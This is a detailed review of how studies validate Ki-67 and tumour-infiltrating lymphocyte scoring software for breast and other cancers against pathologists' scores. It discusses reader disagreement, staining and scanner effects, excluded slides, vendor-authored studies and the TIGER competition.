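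One problem with this advice is that the limits came from the median of many readings, whereas a patient's tumour is normally scored once. In the 2019 study, the 23 scores for one tumour ranged from 8% to 36%, with a median of 14%. The pathologist who gave 36% would have had grounds to recommend chemotherapy. Leung and colleagues suggest studying whether a second pathologist should score any tumour close to a cut-off, for example within 5 points. The 36% score would not have prompted a second reading under that rule, because it is 6 points above the 30% limit.

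### Biopsies and surgical specimens

The same tumour can also have different scores in different specimens. *Systematically higher Ki67 scores on core biopsy samples* (Acs, Leung and colleagues, 2022) compared core biopsies and surgical specimens from 30 patients. Seventeen pathologists scored them with QuPath, a free image-analysis program, each building their own scoring algorithm from shared instructions. The biopsy scores were higher by a median of 5.3 percentage points and a mean of 6.6. The limits of agreement ran from 13.7 points lower on the biopsy to 27 points higher.

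Neighbouring sections from the same block differed by only 0.6 points on average, so the gap did not come from slicing the tissue. Patchy staining is also unlikely to explain it, since that should make the biopsy score too low about as often as too high. Acs and colleagues think the likely cause is that the preservative takes longer to reach the inside of a large specimen, and that this delay lowers the index. They did not vary the fixation time, so this is an inference. They had one core per patient, and some earlier studies had found higher scores on surgical specimens, but the gap appeared in both the British and the Japanese patients.

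A validation study therefore has to compare the software's scores with pathologists' scores from the same type of specimen. Suppose a developer runs software on biopsies but takes the reference scores from pathologists' reports on the surgical specimens. If biopsies score 6.6 points higher on average, a perfect program will appear to read 6.6 points too high, while one that reads 6.6 points too low will appear unbiased. Subtracting 6.6 from every biopsy score would correct the average, but the limits of agreement are too wide for this to correct individual patients' scores reliably.

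The same problem affects studies of drugs given before surgery. If researchers measure Ki-67 on a biopsy before treatment and on the surgical specimen afterwards, the index may fall even if the drug does nothing. Nielsen and colleagues recommend taking core biopsies at both points.

### Lymphocyte infiltration

Pathologists' estimates of the stromal TIL score can differ widely. In *Assessment of Tumor-Infiltrating Lymphocytes in Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* (Baharun, Zailani and colleagues, 2025), two consultant pathologists in Kuala Lumpur scored 64 tumours. They had similar experience, had trained together for two hours on example slides, and could consult extra slides stained for two kinds of lymphocyte. Their stromal scores still had an ICC of only 0.57 for absolute agreement.

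On average the two pathologists' scores were 4 points apart, but the limits of agreement ran from −53 to +44 points. Their scores differed by more than 10 points for 36 of the 64 tumours. Kappa ranged from 0.13 to 0.40, depending on the cut-off. When the pathologists reviewed the disputed slides with a colleague, they attributed the disagreements mainly to lymphocytes spread unevenly through the tumour, an unclear border between tumour and stroma, and small areas packed with immune cells.

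A larger European study measured how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of area. Kilmartin, O'Loughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Intra-Tumour Heterogeneity Is One of the Main Sources of Inter-Observer Variation*, asked 23 breast pathologists to score biopsies from 49 triple-negative cancers. Each pathologist chose at least three areas per biopsy and matched them against reference images in an online scoring aid. The ICC for consistency was 0.63, and absolute agreement may have been worse.

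More than six months later, 14 of the pathologists scored the same biopsies again, this time using areas that one colleague had chosen for everyone. Their ICC rose from 0.66 to 0.80. If the variation between tumours was the same in both rounds, the unexplained variation between readers fell by about half.

That improvement in agreement does not mean the scores became more accurate, since everyone would share any mistake in the choice of areas. A software study that has the program and the pathologists score preselected areas leaves out one of the hardest parts of the task, which is choosing those areas.

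The international TIL working group has run three ring studies, in which many pathologists score the same slides. In *Pitfalls in assessing stromal tumor infiltrating lymphocytes (sTILs) in breast cancer*, Kos, Roblin and colleagues (2020) again found that the readers disagreed mainly because infiltration was uneven. Some readers had also scored tissue outside the tumour or included other types of inflammatory cell. Kilmartin and colleagues note that agreement was excellent in the working group's own study of the scoring aid. Their own lower figure comes from consecutive cases at one hospital, so it is probably a better guide to routine work.

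TIL scores that are unreliable for individual patients can still be useful in research, because random errors partly cancel out across hundreds of patients. In *Interobserver Agreement of PD-L1/SP142 Immunohistochemistry and Tumor-Infiltrating Lymphocytes (TILs) in Distant Metastases*, ten pathologists scored 49 metastatic triple-negative cancers. The results were robust for the group but varied enough to affect treatment decisions for individual patients.

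### What "as good as a pathologist" means

The 2019 Ki-67 study gives every pathologist's score for every surgical specimen, which shows how much the choice of pathologist matters. Two of them, labelled A and L, had the same training and scored the same 30 glass slides. Using the global method, A scored 7 tumours above 20% and L scored 18 above it. A program that reproduced A's scores exactly would therefore classify 11 of the 30 tumours differently from L. A vendor could truthfully say that a program reproducing either pathologist's scores matches a trained pathologist, but if the reference standard were the median of all 23 pathologists, the program based on A would agree with it on 27 tumours and the one based on L on only 20.

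A panel's average is a better reference standard because the readers' individual errors partly cancel out. If those errors are independent, the reliability of an average of k readers is:

Reliability of the average = k × ICC ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

For the stromal TIL scores in Kuala Lumpur, the consistency ICC was 0.58. If readers' errors are independent, averaging three such readers would raise the reliability to 0.81, and averaging five would raise it to 0.87. Reader error also limits how well software can appear to perform. Under the same assumption, the expected correlation between the true score and a reader's score is the square root of the reliability. Even a perfect program would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.76 with one of these pathologists, and 0.90 with the average of three.

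A correlation of 0.95 between a program's scores and a single pathologist's on similar tumours would therefore be suspicious. The program may have learned that pathologist's scoring habits, which can easily happen if the same person labelled the training images.

Averaging a panel's scores does not remove errors that all the readers share, and a panel may be small. In the TIGER competition for TIL software, van Rijthoven and colleagues used the median pathologist score as the reference, but the number of pathologists varied from 1 to 40 between groups of patients. A fair study would compare each pathologist with the median of the others, then compare the program with the same panel. This would show whether the program's scores fall within the normal range of disagreement between pathologists.

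### Alternatives to a panel's average

Adjudication, in which another pathologist reviews disputed cases, takes less work than having a whole panel score every slide. In Kuala Lumpur, a third pathologist scored the 36 tumours on which the first two differed widely, and the final score was the average of the two closest readings. The absolute-agreement ICC for stromal TILs rose to 0.70. However, this method discards the outlying reading even when it is correct, and nobody reviews cases in which the first two pathologists made the same mistake.

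Counting every tumour cell by hand removes the error that comes from sampling part of a tumour, but it is rarely practical. In the biopsy study, counting about 400 nuclei took a median of 3 minutes. At that pace, a slide with 199,000 tumour cells would take about 25 hours. The person counting would still have to decide which nuclei belong to the tumour and which are brown.

A second stain can resolve some of these decisions for lymphocytes. Van Rijthoven and colleagues restained H&E slides with antibodies that mark lymphocytes, then transferred the marked positions to the original images. This identifies individual lymphocytes more objectively, but they did it for only four slides. It also does not show where the tumour ends, which affects the stromal score.

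Gene-expression tests avoid visual scoring by measuring RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions for making a protein. In *An international reproducibility study validating quantitative determination of ERBB2, ESR1, PGR*, measurements of RNA from MKI67, the gene for Ki-67, had an ICC of 0.98 between sites, far better than pathologists achieve with the stained protein. These tests measure an amount of RNA rather than the percentage of tumour nuclei that stain for Ki-67, so their results can show whether software ranks tumours sensibly but not whether an index of 18% is correct.

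*Evaluation of the international Ki67 working group cut point recommendations* compared Ki-67 scores with the results of a 21-gene recurrence-risk test in 307 women. The Ki-67 scores came from hot spots on core biopsies, while the gene test used tissue from surgery. If the two tests disagree about a patient, the cause could be the different specimens, the rule for counting Ki-67 or the fact that the gene test measures more than cell division.

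Patient outcomes, such as relapse or survival, are independent of how anyone scored a slide, but treatment and how far the cancer had spread also affect them. Researchers may need many patients and years of follow-up to see a difference. Comparing scores with outcomes also tests clinical validity rather than counting accuracy. A program whose Ki-67 scores are all 8 points too high could still predict relapse as well as an accurate one.

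## Ki-67 software compared with pathologists on stored slides

Most of the evidence on Ki-67 software is retrospective, meaning it comes from slides in hospital archives. Retrospective studies are cheap and put no patient at risk, but the researchers choose the slides, the part of each slide to score and the pathologists. These choices can affect the result as much as the software's quality does.

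### Single nuclei and small patches

In *Automated Assessment of Ki-67 Labeling Index Using Cell-Level Detection and Classification*, Tsuneki, Li and Kanavati (2026) tested a program on Ki-67 slides from 320 cases at Mita Hospital in Tokyo. Of these, 169 were breast cancers and the rest were lung, stomach, colon and uterine cancers. All the slides were stained with the same antibody and scanned with the same scanner model. The program finds each nucleus with StarDist, a publicly available tool, then classifies it as positive or negative with a small neural network.

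On 241,000 hand-labelled nuclei from cases outside the training set, the network had an area under the curve of 98%. This is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive nucleus higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 50%. Positive nuclei are brown and negative ones are blue, which makes the task easier than it may appear from the 98% figure. A simple colour threshold had already reached 91%.

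The area under the curve also measures only how well the network ranks nuclei. Calculating an index requires a fixed cutoff between positive and negative nuclei, and a badly placed cutoff gives the wrong index even if the ranking is perfect. The area under the curve does not measure whether the program finds every nucleus or can tell tumour cells from other cells.

The comparison with pathologists was far smaller. Three pathologists, each with more than ten years' experience, scored 20 square patches of tumour about a quarter of a millimetre wide, each from a different slide. The median of their scores was the reference standard. The program's scores had a 0.99 correlation with this median and differed from it by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Adding the program as a fourth reader raised the ICC from 0.93 to 0.95. On these patches, the program agreed with the pathologists about as well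 as they agreed with one another.

The patches provide little evidence of how the program performs near a cut-off. The pathologists' median was above 20% for 16 of the 20 patches, between 10% and 20% for two, and below 10% for two. The program put 19 patches in the same group as the pathologists' median (kappa 0.87), but a program that scored every patch above 20% would have matched on 16.

Most of the error, about 88%, was also in one direction. The bias was 2.5 points and the average error regardless of direction was 3.3 points; the two would be equal if every error had the same sign. Tsuneki and colleagues call the bias minimal, but 2.5 points is enough to move a tumour at 18% or 22% across a 20% cut-off.

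In the published peer reviews, the reviewers asked how Tsuneki and colleagues had divided the cases. The researchers replied that about 45% went to training, 5% to validation during training and 50% to testing. One reviewer called this split unusual and the test share excessive. The researchers answered that a larger test set gives more confidence, that the task is "extremely simple" because it depends so heavily on colour, and that more training images had not helped. This defence is reasonable. They had also split the data by case, so nuclei from the same case could not appear in both training and testing.

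Tsuneki and colleagues do not state whether the 20 patches that the pathologists scored came from the test cases, a more serious gap that the reviewers did not ask about. If the team picked the patches at random from all 320 cases, about nine would have come from cases that also supplied nuclei for training the network. All three authors work for Medmain, a Japanese company that develops pathology software. They told the reviewers that they claimed no novelty and wanted only to add to the evidence on an existing method.

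### Two systems on the same lung tumours

Running two products on the same cases allows a fairer comparison than setting one study's figures against another's. *Ki-67 Proliferation Index in Pulmonary Neuroendocrine Neoplasms* (Teoman, Turkmen Usta and colleagues, 2026) tested Roche's uPath and Virasoft's Virasight on the same 63 lung tumours at a Turkish university hospital. The tumours were 29 typical carcinoids, which usually grow slowly, 13 more aggressive atypical carcinoids, and 21 large cell neuroendocrine carcinomas, the most aggressive of the three types. In the lung, unlike the digestive tract, Ki-67 is not part of the official grading system, but many pathologists use it as supporting evidence.

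An experienced pathologist marked the hot spot on each slide. Four pathologists then counted about 2,000 cells in it, and both systems scored the same area. Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two methods rank the tumours, was 0.96 between Roche's system and the pathologists, 0.90 between Virasoft's and the pathologists, and 0.93 between the two systems. A linear fit between Roche's scores and each pathologist's explained 92% to 94% of the variation, compared with 81% to 83% for Virasoft's, which had a few large discrepancies among high-scoring tumours. In one hot spot shown in the paper, Roche's system gave 45.7% and Virasoft's 48.2%.

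Each system had its own scanner, so the study cannot show why the systems differed. Teoman and colleagues adjusted the colours of the images to reduce the effect of the scanners, and concluded that such software gives reliable results across scanning platforms. Showing this would have required running each system on images from both scanners.

The pathologists agreed least on atypical carcinoids, with an ICC of 0.84, compared with 0.96 for typical carcinoids, 0.98 for large cell carcinomas and 0.998 for all 63 cases together. The ICC is lower partly because scores for atypical carcinoids ranged only from 11% to 21.5%, and the ICC falls when scores vary less between patients. The correlations between the software and the pathologists combine all three types, so they may be too optimistic for atypical carcinoids.

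The kappas have a similar weakness. With cut-offs at 10% and 25%, they were 0.88 for Roche and 0.83 for Virasoft. But by the pathologists' count, no typical carcinoid was above 7.75% and no large cell carcinoma was below 35.2%, so someone who knew only the diagnosis could have put all 63 tumours in the right group. If each system's groups were about as large as the pathologists', the kappas correspond to about five tumours in the wrong group for Roche and about seven for Virasoft. Both systems would probably do worse on a set with more borderline tumours.

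### When the software chooses where to count

Counting cells in an area that a pathologist has already marked is easier than finding the area. In *Advancing Ki67 hotspot detection in breast cancer*, Zwager, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested two programs from the Danish company Visiopharm that locate the hot spot automatically, using 135 breast cancers from Groningen. One program used deep learning to find the tumour on the Ki-67 slide. The other aligned that slide with a neighbouring section stained with a second antibody to mark epithelial cells, the cells from which breast cancers arise. For comparison, two observers each looked for a hot spot and counted 500 cells in it.

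The deep-learning program had a correlation of 0.95 with the observers' average, higher than the 0.87 between the two observers. But its scores were higher than the manual ones, with a mean of 38.3% compared with 28.8% and a median of 31.6% compared with 21.2%. More than half of the tumours therefore scored above 30% with the program, while fewer than half did by hand. If a hospital switched from manual hot-spot counts to this program and kept its old cut-off, many patients would move into the high group.

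Some increase is expected, because a program can search the whole tumour for the hot spot, while a person compares a few places by eye. But a search for the highest score also picks up chance variation. Suppose every part of a tumour has a true index of 20% and a program compares 100 separate squares of 500 nuclei. Chance alone would raise the highest score to about 24.5%. In the Groningen cases with the largest discrepancies, the programs had chosen squares at the tumour's edge with almost exactly 500 tumour cells, the minimum allowed. The observers had tended to choose dense areas inside the tumour.

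Zwager and colleagues conclude that the programs detected hot spots more accurately. The programs gave higher scores, but the study had no follow-up data to test whether these scores were more useful.

Other evidence confirms that software can correlate well with manual counts overall yet agree poorly with them at a cut-off. *Reliability and Variability of Ki-67 Digital Image Analysis Methods for Clinical Diagnostics* compared five methods with manual counts on 278 breast cancers. The best, a deep-learning system called piNET, had an ICC of 0.85, close to what the Ki67 Working Group found among trained pathologists. Its kappa was 0.73 at cut-offs of 20% and 25%. No method reached a kappa of 0.8, the level the researchers considered clinically relevant, at any common cut-off.

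The person operating the software can also affect the score. The same study found an ICC of 0.89 between repeated scorings of the same cases with the free program QuPath. Users of such semi-automatic programs choose settings and correct outlines by hand, so a published accuracy figure applies to the program as used with that study's settings and operators.

Comparing averages is even less informative, because opposite differences can cancel out. *Guestimating Molecular Subtyping of Breast Cancer by Ki67* had three pathologists and an AI system score 146 biopsies. Their means were 17.4% and 18.4% respectively, which was not a statistically significant difference. The study also sorted 134 of the tumours with gene tests. Among the slower-growing luminal A tumours, the AI's average (a geometric mean) was 15.6% and the pathologists' was 13.3%. Among the luminal B tumours, the AI's average was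 23.6% and the pathologists' was 26.0%. The software therefore scored luminal A tumours 2.3 percentage points higher than the pathologists did, on average, and luminal B tumours 2.4 points lower. Both differences move scores towards the middle of the range, where the usual cut-offs lie.

### How the antibody and staining machine change the count

In all the comparisons above, the software and the pathologists assessed slides with the same stain. A program that performs well on these slides may give different results in another laboratory, because the colour of a nucleus does not depend only on how much Ki-67 it contains.

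Laboratories can choose between several antibody clones, each of which recognises Ki-67 slightly differently. Some buy the antibody ready to use, and others dilute a concentrate. Before applying it, they heat the section to reopen parts of the protein that fixation has blocked. A detection kit then produces the brown deposit, and the staining machine controls the times and temperatures. A more sensitive combination of these turns faintly positive nuclei visibly brown, while a less sensitive one leaves them blue. If 150 nuclei in 1,000 contain plenty of Ki-67 and another 80 contain very little, one laboratory could report an index of 15% and another 23%.

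Badve, White and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical Comparison of Commonly Used Laboratory-Developed Tests for the Assessment of Ki-67*, measured the size of these differences. They stained breast cancers on tissue microarrays with Agilent's FDA-approved test and with three other common combinations of clone and machine. The approved test uses the MIB-1 clone on the Dako Omnis machine. Five pathologists scored the digital images. The table treats the approved test as the reference standard, with a 20% cut-off.

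| Antibody clone and machine | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| MIB-1, Dako Autostainer Link 48 | 24.8% | 99.5% |
| K2, Leica Bond-III | 25.1% | 100% |
| 30-9, Ventana BenchMark Ultra | 99.3% | 53.6% |

The first two combinations missed about three quarters of the tumours that were high on the approved test. The third found nearly all of them, but also classed as high almost half of the tumours that were low on the approved test. None reached the study's target of 85% overall agreement. MIB-1 gave very different results on two machines, so readers cannot interpret a score if the report names only the antibody.

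Badve and colleagues also ran Mindpeak's Breast Ki-67 software on the images. Its ICC was 0.7, within the pathologists' range of 0.6 to 0.8, but its 95% interval was wide (0.4 to 0.9). Training the pathologists in the approved test's scoring method did not substantially change agreement. Better counting could not have solved the problem, because the nuclei had different colours.

The 20% cut-off belongs to the approved test, which is not necessarily the most accurate of the four. Agilent defines the test's score as the percentage of stained cells across the whole invasive tumour. Faragalla and colleagues had already asked how the cut-off would apply to other tests.

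An earlier study, *Impact of primary antibody clone format and stainer platform*, found differences in the same direction. Ready-to-use 30-9 on a Ventana machine gave an index 10.4 points above the average of all combinations tested, and ready-to-use MIB-1 on the Dako Autostainer gave one 8.6 points below it. Laboratories routinely use both of these commercial products, yet their results differed by 19 points. The Groningen laboratory used 30-9 on a Ventana machine, which may help explain why even its manual scores were fairly high.

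External quality schemes catch bad staining but do not make scores interchangeable. For NordiQC's *Assessment Run 72 2024 Ki67* (2024), 443 laboratories stained sections of the same tissues, and experts passed 90% of them. Of the 44 failures, 41 had staining that was too weak, which lowers the index. Ready-to-use 30-9 passed in 98% of laboratories and ready-to-use K2 in all eight that used it on Leica machines, although these are two of the clones that gave nearly opposite results in Badve's study. The experts judge whether the stain looks right, and for one test tumour the scheme accepted any index from 30% to 70%.

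A hospital also cannot reliably predict from the clone whether its scores will be high or low. Faragalla and colleagues cite data from 374 laboratories in a UK quality scheme, in which K2 was among the clones with the highest average scores, whereas Badve and colleagues found that K2 gave scores that were too low. Differences in local procedure could explain this. Among laboratories that used the same concentrated MIB-1 and a similar heating step, the NordiQC experts rated the stain optimal in all 6 with Dako machines, 33 of 47 with Ventana machines and only 6 of 19 with Leica machines. The experts could find no reason for this in the laboratories' records.

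### Fixation and storage

Delay before fixation may lower the Ki-67 index sooner than the Working Group's 16-hour figure suggests. In *Pre-analytical variables affecting breast cancer biomarker expression*, researchers fixed samples from one specimen after different delays. The index stayed at 38% to 40% for up to one hour, had fallen noticeably by two hours and dropped sharply after four. One specimen cannot show how much tumours vary, but the result supports US professional bodies' advice, reported in *Before the Pathology Report*, to fix tissue within an hour and record the times.

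Tissue storage is a particular problem for retrospective studies. According to *High Ki67 expression, HER2 overexpression, and low progesterone receptor levels*, Ki-67 deteriorates more than hormone receptors or HER2 when tissue is stored for a long time in wax blocks, and the Working Group advises testing within five years. If researchers cut new sections from older blocks, the software and the pathologists both score the weaker stain, so they may agree just as closely. But their scores may be lower than the hospital would get from fresh tissue, and a cut-off based on them could be too low.

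### Scanners

Scanners differ in their lamps, lenses, sensors and colour processing, so the same nucleus can look darker or browner in one image than in another. To measure how much this changes the Ki-67 count, researchers need to scan the same slides on several machines and run a locked model on all the images.

Rosario, Stoy and Blom did this on a very small scale in *Clinical Validation and Implementation of an Artificial Intelligence Model for Digital Analysis*, a poster hosted by the software company Aiforia. They scanned three slides on 18 scanners. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 2.2% to 5.4% between scanners and 0.5% to 3.9% for repeat scans on the same scanner. For a tumour with an index of 20%, a coefficient of 5.4% is a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. This is much smaller than the 19-point gap between two staining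 products, but three slides are too few to show how the model performs on pale stains or unusual tumours.

Larger studies of scanners have tested other kinds of software. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts* (2026) used 384 breast cancer slides, each scanned on five machines, to test 14 general-purpose networks. Most were pathology foundation models, which developers train on large collections of slides and then adapt to particular tasks. The study concluded that scanner differences undermine such models. It did not measure Ki-67 scoring, so it cannot show how many percentage points a Ki-67 index would change between scanners.

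A larger or more specialised model does not guarantee better results on a new set of slides either. *K-CLUE* (2026) examined how well general-purpose networks separate positive from negative nuclei. Performance varied between datasets and did not depend on the network's size or on whether it had trained on pathology images. The networks separated the two kinds of nuclei when staining was one of the main differences between the images, but could miss the distinction when other differences were larger.

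Many programs adjust the colours in each image to match a reference image. This can compensate for a scanner that makes everything slightly too yellow, but a strong correction could make pale nuclei look positive.

### Slides the software cannot score

Slides can drop out of a study before accuracy is measured. In Groningen, Zwager and colleagues began with 154 consecutive cancers and excluded 19 because of staining or image errors. The program that relied on a second section then failed on 37 of the remaining 135 because the sections were of poor quality or cut in the wrong order. Zwager and colleagues report success rates of 73% for this program and 100% for the deep-learning one. The rates are 64% and 88% if all 154 cancers are counted.

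Those 154 cases are the more useful denominator for a hospital because it still has to give each patient a result. Mayo Clinic Laboratories, for example, switches to manual scoring when it cannot scan a slide for automated analysis. If a hospital tests 3,000 tumours a year and 12% drop out, pathologists will have to score 360 without the software.

Excluding slides also makes the remaining results look better, because the excluded slides are often the hard ones. In *Development of a Ki-67-based clinical trial assay for neoadjuvant endocrine therapy response*, two pathologists independently marked areas on 61 samples for a program to score. The program could not properly separate cancer cells from benign ones in five samples, which had many lymphocytes, sparse tumour cells, numerous stained cells in the supporting tissue or a faint stain. The researchers excluded these five and reported a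 correlation of 0.89. At a cut-off of 2.7%, results agreed in 52 of the remaining 56 samples (93%). Counting the five excluded samples as failures lowers agreement to 85%.

Some exclusions happen earlier and are harder to notice. Tsuneki and colleagues chose patches without artefacts or non-tumour tissue, which removed two common sources of error. Teoman and colleagues excluded small biopsies to ensure there was enough tissue for a hot spot. Both choices are defensible in a study of counting, but hospitals also have to score small biopsies and slides with artefacts or non-tumour tissue.

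The deep-learning program in Groningen scored all 135 cases, but some of those scores may be wrong, because a program can fail without warning and still return a score. A study should therefore report separately the slides that the software rejected, the slides that it scored but a pathologist judged unusable, and the slides with an accepted score. It should also give the pathologists' scores for the first two groups, because the same number of failures matters more if they cluster among tumours near a cut-off than if they are spread evenly.

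### Studies by vendors and by independent groups

Company employees wrote the Tokyo study, and two of the Groningen authors worked for Visiopharm. *Quantitative immunohistochemistry analysis of breast Ki67 based on artificial intelligence* had some authors from the software firm Konfoong. In 80 breast cancers from one hospital, it found an ICC of 0.97 between its software and a senior pathologist, and 0.94 between the software and a junior one.

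Everyone who wrote the lung study worked in the university's pathology department, not for Roche or Virasoft. Yet the study reported a correlation of 0.96 for Roche's product, as high as the figures in several company studies. Zwager and colleagues published their 27% failure rate and a gap of nearly ten points between the software and manual scores. In these few studies, the choice of area and the spread of scores seem to explain the high figures better than who employed the researchers. Independence still matters, because a company can decide which results to publish.

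Marketing claims are harder to assess than either kind of study. In LabMedica's *AI Digital Pathology Platform Standardizes IHC Scoring in Breast Cancer*, a pathologist at the Institut Curie in Paris says Ibex's software was 94% accurate for Ki-67 against an expert reference score. This might mean that 94% of the software's scores were within a few points of the experts', or that the software and the experts placed 94% of tumours on the same side of a cut-off.

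Hospitals that build their own software also have an interest in its success, and they often have few slides. *AI-Driven CAD for Histological Analysis in Mountain Regions*, by Calabrese, Salvemini and colleagues, describes a program for the Parini Hospital in Aosta, Italy, that uses a 20% Ki-67 cut-off. They adjusted it on images from 32 patients in a separate dataset and tested it on 13 of the hospital's own slides. Even if such a program put all 13 tumours on the correct side of the cut-off, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 77%. Calabrese and colleagues note that makers of commercial programs often do not disclose their methods or validation data. Without those data, a hospital cannot make this calculation.

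## Infiltration software compared with pathologists on stored slides

Ki-67 software can rely heavily on colour, but on an H&E slide lymphocytes are the same blue-purple as other nuclei, so infiltration software has to recognise them by their size, shape and surroundings. It also has to locate the tumour, whether it scores lymphocytes or traces invasion. Mistakes in locating the tumour matter at least as much as mistakes about cells.

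### From detected cells to a stromal TIL score

Pathologists estimate by eye how much of the stroma immune cells cover. Martínez Vidal, Tsiknakis and colleagues (2024), in *The analytical and clinical validity of AI algorithms to score TILs*, used a formula called easTILs to calculate a similar percentage from detected cells:

easTILs = 100 × area of immune cells ÷ (area of the analysed region − area of tumour cells)

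Suppose the region measures 10 square millimetres and tumour cells cover 4 of them. The formula treats the other 6 as stroma. If the program detects 15,000 immune cells that each cover 40 square micrometres, they occupy 0.6 square millimetres and the score is 10%. If a second program detected the same cells but drew tighter outlines, so that each covered 30 square micrometres, the score would be 7.5%.

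The formula calculates the stroma by subtraction, so everything in the region that is not a tumour cell counts as stroma, including dead tissue. A person or an earlier step in the program has to remove such areas first.

One of the programs that do not outline cells divides the tumour into squares 50 micrometres wide and reports the percentage that contain lymphocytes. A single lymphocyte covers less than a fiftieth of a square but can make the whole square positive, so this method tends to give higher scores. Its denominator is also the whole tumour region, not just the stroma.

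### Ten programs on the same breast cancers

Few studies had directly compared infiltration-scoring programs before Martínez Vidal and colleagues tested ten on triple-negative breast cancers. They built seven in the free program QuPath, training them on 10 to 50 slides from Yale, and added three existing deep-learning programs. They compared each program's scores with a pathologist's.

On 42 other slides from Yale, the Spearman correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.84. On slides from 215 Swedish patients they ranged from 0.63 to 0.73, and every program did worse than it had at Yale. Extra training slides helped only modestly. For one type of program, training on 50 slides instead of 10 raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.83 on the Yale slides. On the Swedish slides, the correlation was 0.70 with 10 training slides, 0.68 with 20 or 40, and 0.73 with 50.

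The Swedish hospital group used a different scanner, which Martínez Vidal and colleagues suggest contributed to the drop in correlation. The Swedish scores also covered a much narrower range, which by itself lowers a correlation, and the two effects cannot be separated in this study.

The programs differed more seriously in the size of their scores. Two of the deep-learning programs drew tight outlines around cells and gave low scores in a narrow range, while the program that used squares gave a spread more like the pathologists'. Martínez Vidal and colleagues therefore recommend comparing programs on their continuous scores rather than at a shared cut-off. That is sensible for research but does not help a hospital that wants to apply a published cut-off of 10%, because the same patient could score above it with one program and below it with another.

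Two features of the study limit what can be concluded from the correlations. People drew the region of invasive cancer on each slide by hand, so the programs did not have to find it. Two pathologists each scored a different half of the slides, so the study could not measure how well they agreed. This split resembles routine practice, which the researchers consider an advantage, but it leaves no way to tell how much of the gap between a correlation of 0.7 and a perfect 1.0 comes from the software and how much from the pathologists.

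### TIGER: eight scoring programs and a hidden test

Many studies of programs that detect immune cells report no test on outside data. Dunenova, Sarsembayev and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in *Machine learning-based assessment of tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes in breast cancer histopathology*. Only 6 of the 19 studies that mainly concerned finding or classifying immune cells reported external validation, compared with 19 of the other 32, which predicted survival or treatment response. Only one of the 51 reported calibration, which checks whether predicted values match observed ones.

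The TIGER competition gave developers a shared outside test. The organisers released slides on which pathologists had marked tissue and lymphocytes, and teams used these to train their programs. The teams then uploaded the programs to a website that ran them on slides no team could see. This prevents the common mistake of repeatedly adjusting a program until it does well on the test slides.

van Rijthoven and colleagues analysed nine of the resulting programs, four from universities or other public institutions and five from companies. One was the organisers' own, which they had offered as a baseline to beat. After the competition they added a larger set of slides from hospitals and clinical trials. All the cancers were triple-negative or HER2-positive, so the results say nothing about the more common cancers that have hormone receptors but lack high levels of HER2.

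The programs were not especially good at finding individual lymphocytes. Pathologists had marked these cells in 1,879 small regions from 168 slides, with one pathologist per slide. A program's mark counted as correct if it fell within 4 micrometres of the pathologist's, roughly half the width of a lymphocyte. The researchers measured the share of cells each program found at six permitted rates of false alarms, from 10 to 300 per square millimetre. Across the six rates, the best program found an average of 55% of the cells and the worst found 3%.

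A program with a low detection score can still produce a useful TIL score. If it consistently finds about half the lymphocytes on every slide, it will still rank the slides correctly. The next test was therefore more relevant to patients. Eight programs scored 2,582 cancers that at least one pathologist had scored for stromal TILs, and the researchers calculated a Spearman correlation for each program in each of seven patient groups. The correlations averaged 0.61 and ranged from 0.26 to 0.85.

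Van Rijthoven and colleagues call this strong agreement on average. The 0.61 understates the programs' accuracy because pathologists disagree with each other, and even a perfect program would reach only about 0.76 against one of the Kuala Lumpur pathologists. But within each group, all eight programs scored the same slides against the same reference, so the weakest programs' lower scores came from the programs themselves, not from disagreement between pathologists.

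Much of the difference seems to come from how each program selected the area to count. Several drew one continuous line around all the patches of tissue they had identified as tumour. If such a program misclassifies a distant patch of normal tissue as cancer, the line expands to include that patch and everything in between. Of the four programs with weak correlations in some groups, three relied strongly on this kind of boundary, and the fourth, Vuno, relied on the area around the tumour.

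Biototem, Sri and CellsVision had the highest correlations with pathologists. Biototem outlined tumours accurately enough that boundary errors affected its scores less, while Sri and CellsVision defined the scoring area in other ways. Tiager was also among the three best at outlining tissue and finding cells, yet its correlation with pathologists was weak in some groups. A vendor's figures for outlining and cell detection are therefore a poor guide to how well its TIL scores will match a pathologist's.

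On average, correlations were highest in the one group with surgical specimens; the other six groups had needle biopsies. The researchers note that the training slides included more surgical specimens, which may have led developers to focus on them. A hospital that plans to score biopsies before treatment should ask for results on biopsies alone.

These correlations compare only the order of the scores, not their size. The organisers had asked for scores between 0 and 100, but each program spread its scores over that range differently, so the researchers could not use cut-offs from earlier studies, such as 30%. They instead divided patients at each program's median score. This worked for research, but the median depends on which patients are in the study. TIGER does not show how many patients a program and a pathologist would put on the same side of a clinical cut-off.

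Because the researchers could access the hidden test slides only indirectly, they could not examine individual errors to see, for example, whether a program had counted a dense cluster of lymphocytes that pathologists would have left out.

### A melanoma study of repeatability

Lymphocytes are also a favourable sign in melanoma, but pathologists lack a widely accepted way to score them. In *Pathologist-Read vs AI-Driven Assessment of Tumor-Infiltrating Lymphocytes in Melanoma* (Aung, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 98 people from 45 institutions signed up to score the same 60 slide images. One group, made up of pathologists, scored the slides by eye. The other group, most of whom were not pathologists, outlined the tumour and ran a program in QuPath. Everyone first had to complete a training course on TIL scoring.

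About a third of the software group and a quarter of the manual group dropped out. After two exclusions, 38 software users and 29 pathologists remained.

| Method | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software, five different TIL scores | ICC | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| Pathologists, stromal TIL score | ICC | 0.60 |
| Pathologists, older three-level grade | Kendall's W | 0.44 |

Kendall's W measures how similarly several people rank the same cases, and 1 means perfect agreement. Both manual results are clearly worse than the software's, although W and the ICC are not directly comparable. The 11 board-certified pathologists in the software group agreed with one another about as well as the 27 other users did.

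However, the comparison favours the software. All 38 users ran the same program on the same images, whose colours the researchers had already standardised. Aung and colleagues acknowledge that the scores could therefore differ only because users outlined different areas. The pathologists had to choose an area, recognise the cells and estimate a percentage, and they could differ at every step. The study shows that the choice of outline had little effect on the program's scores, but it does not test whether the scores would stay the same if each institution had stained and scanned the slides itself.

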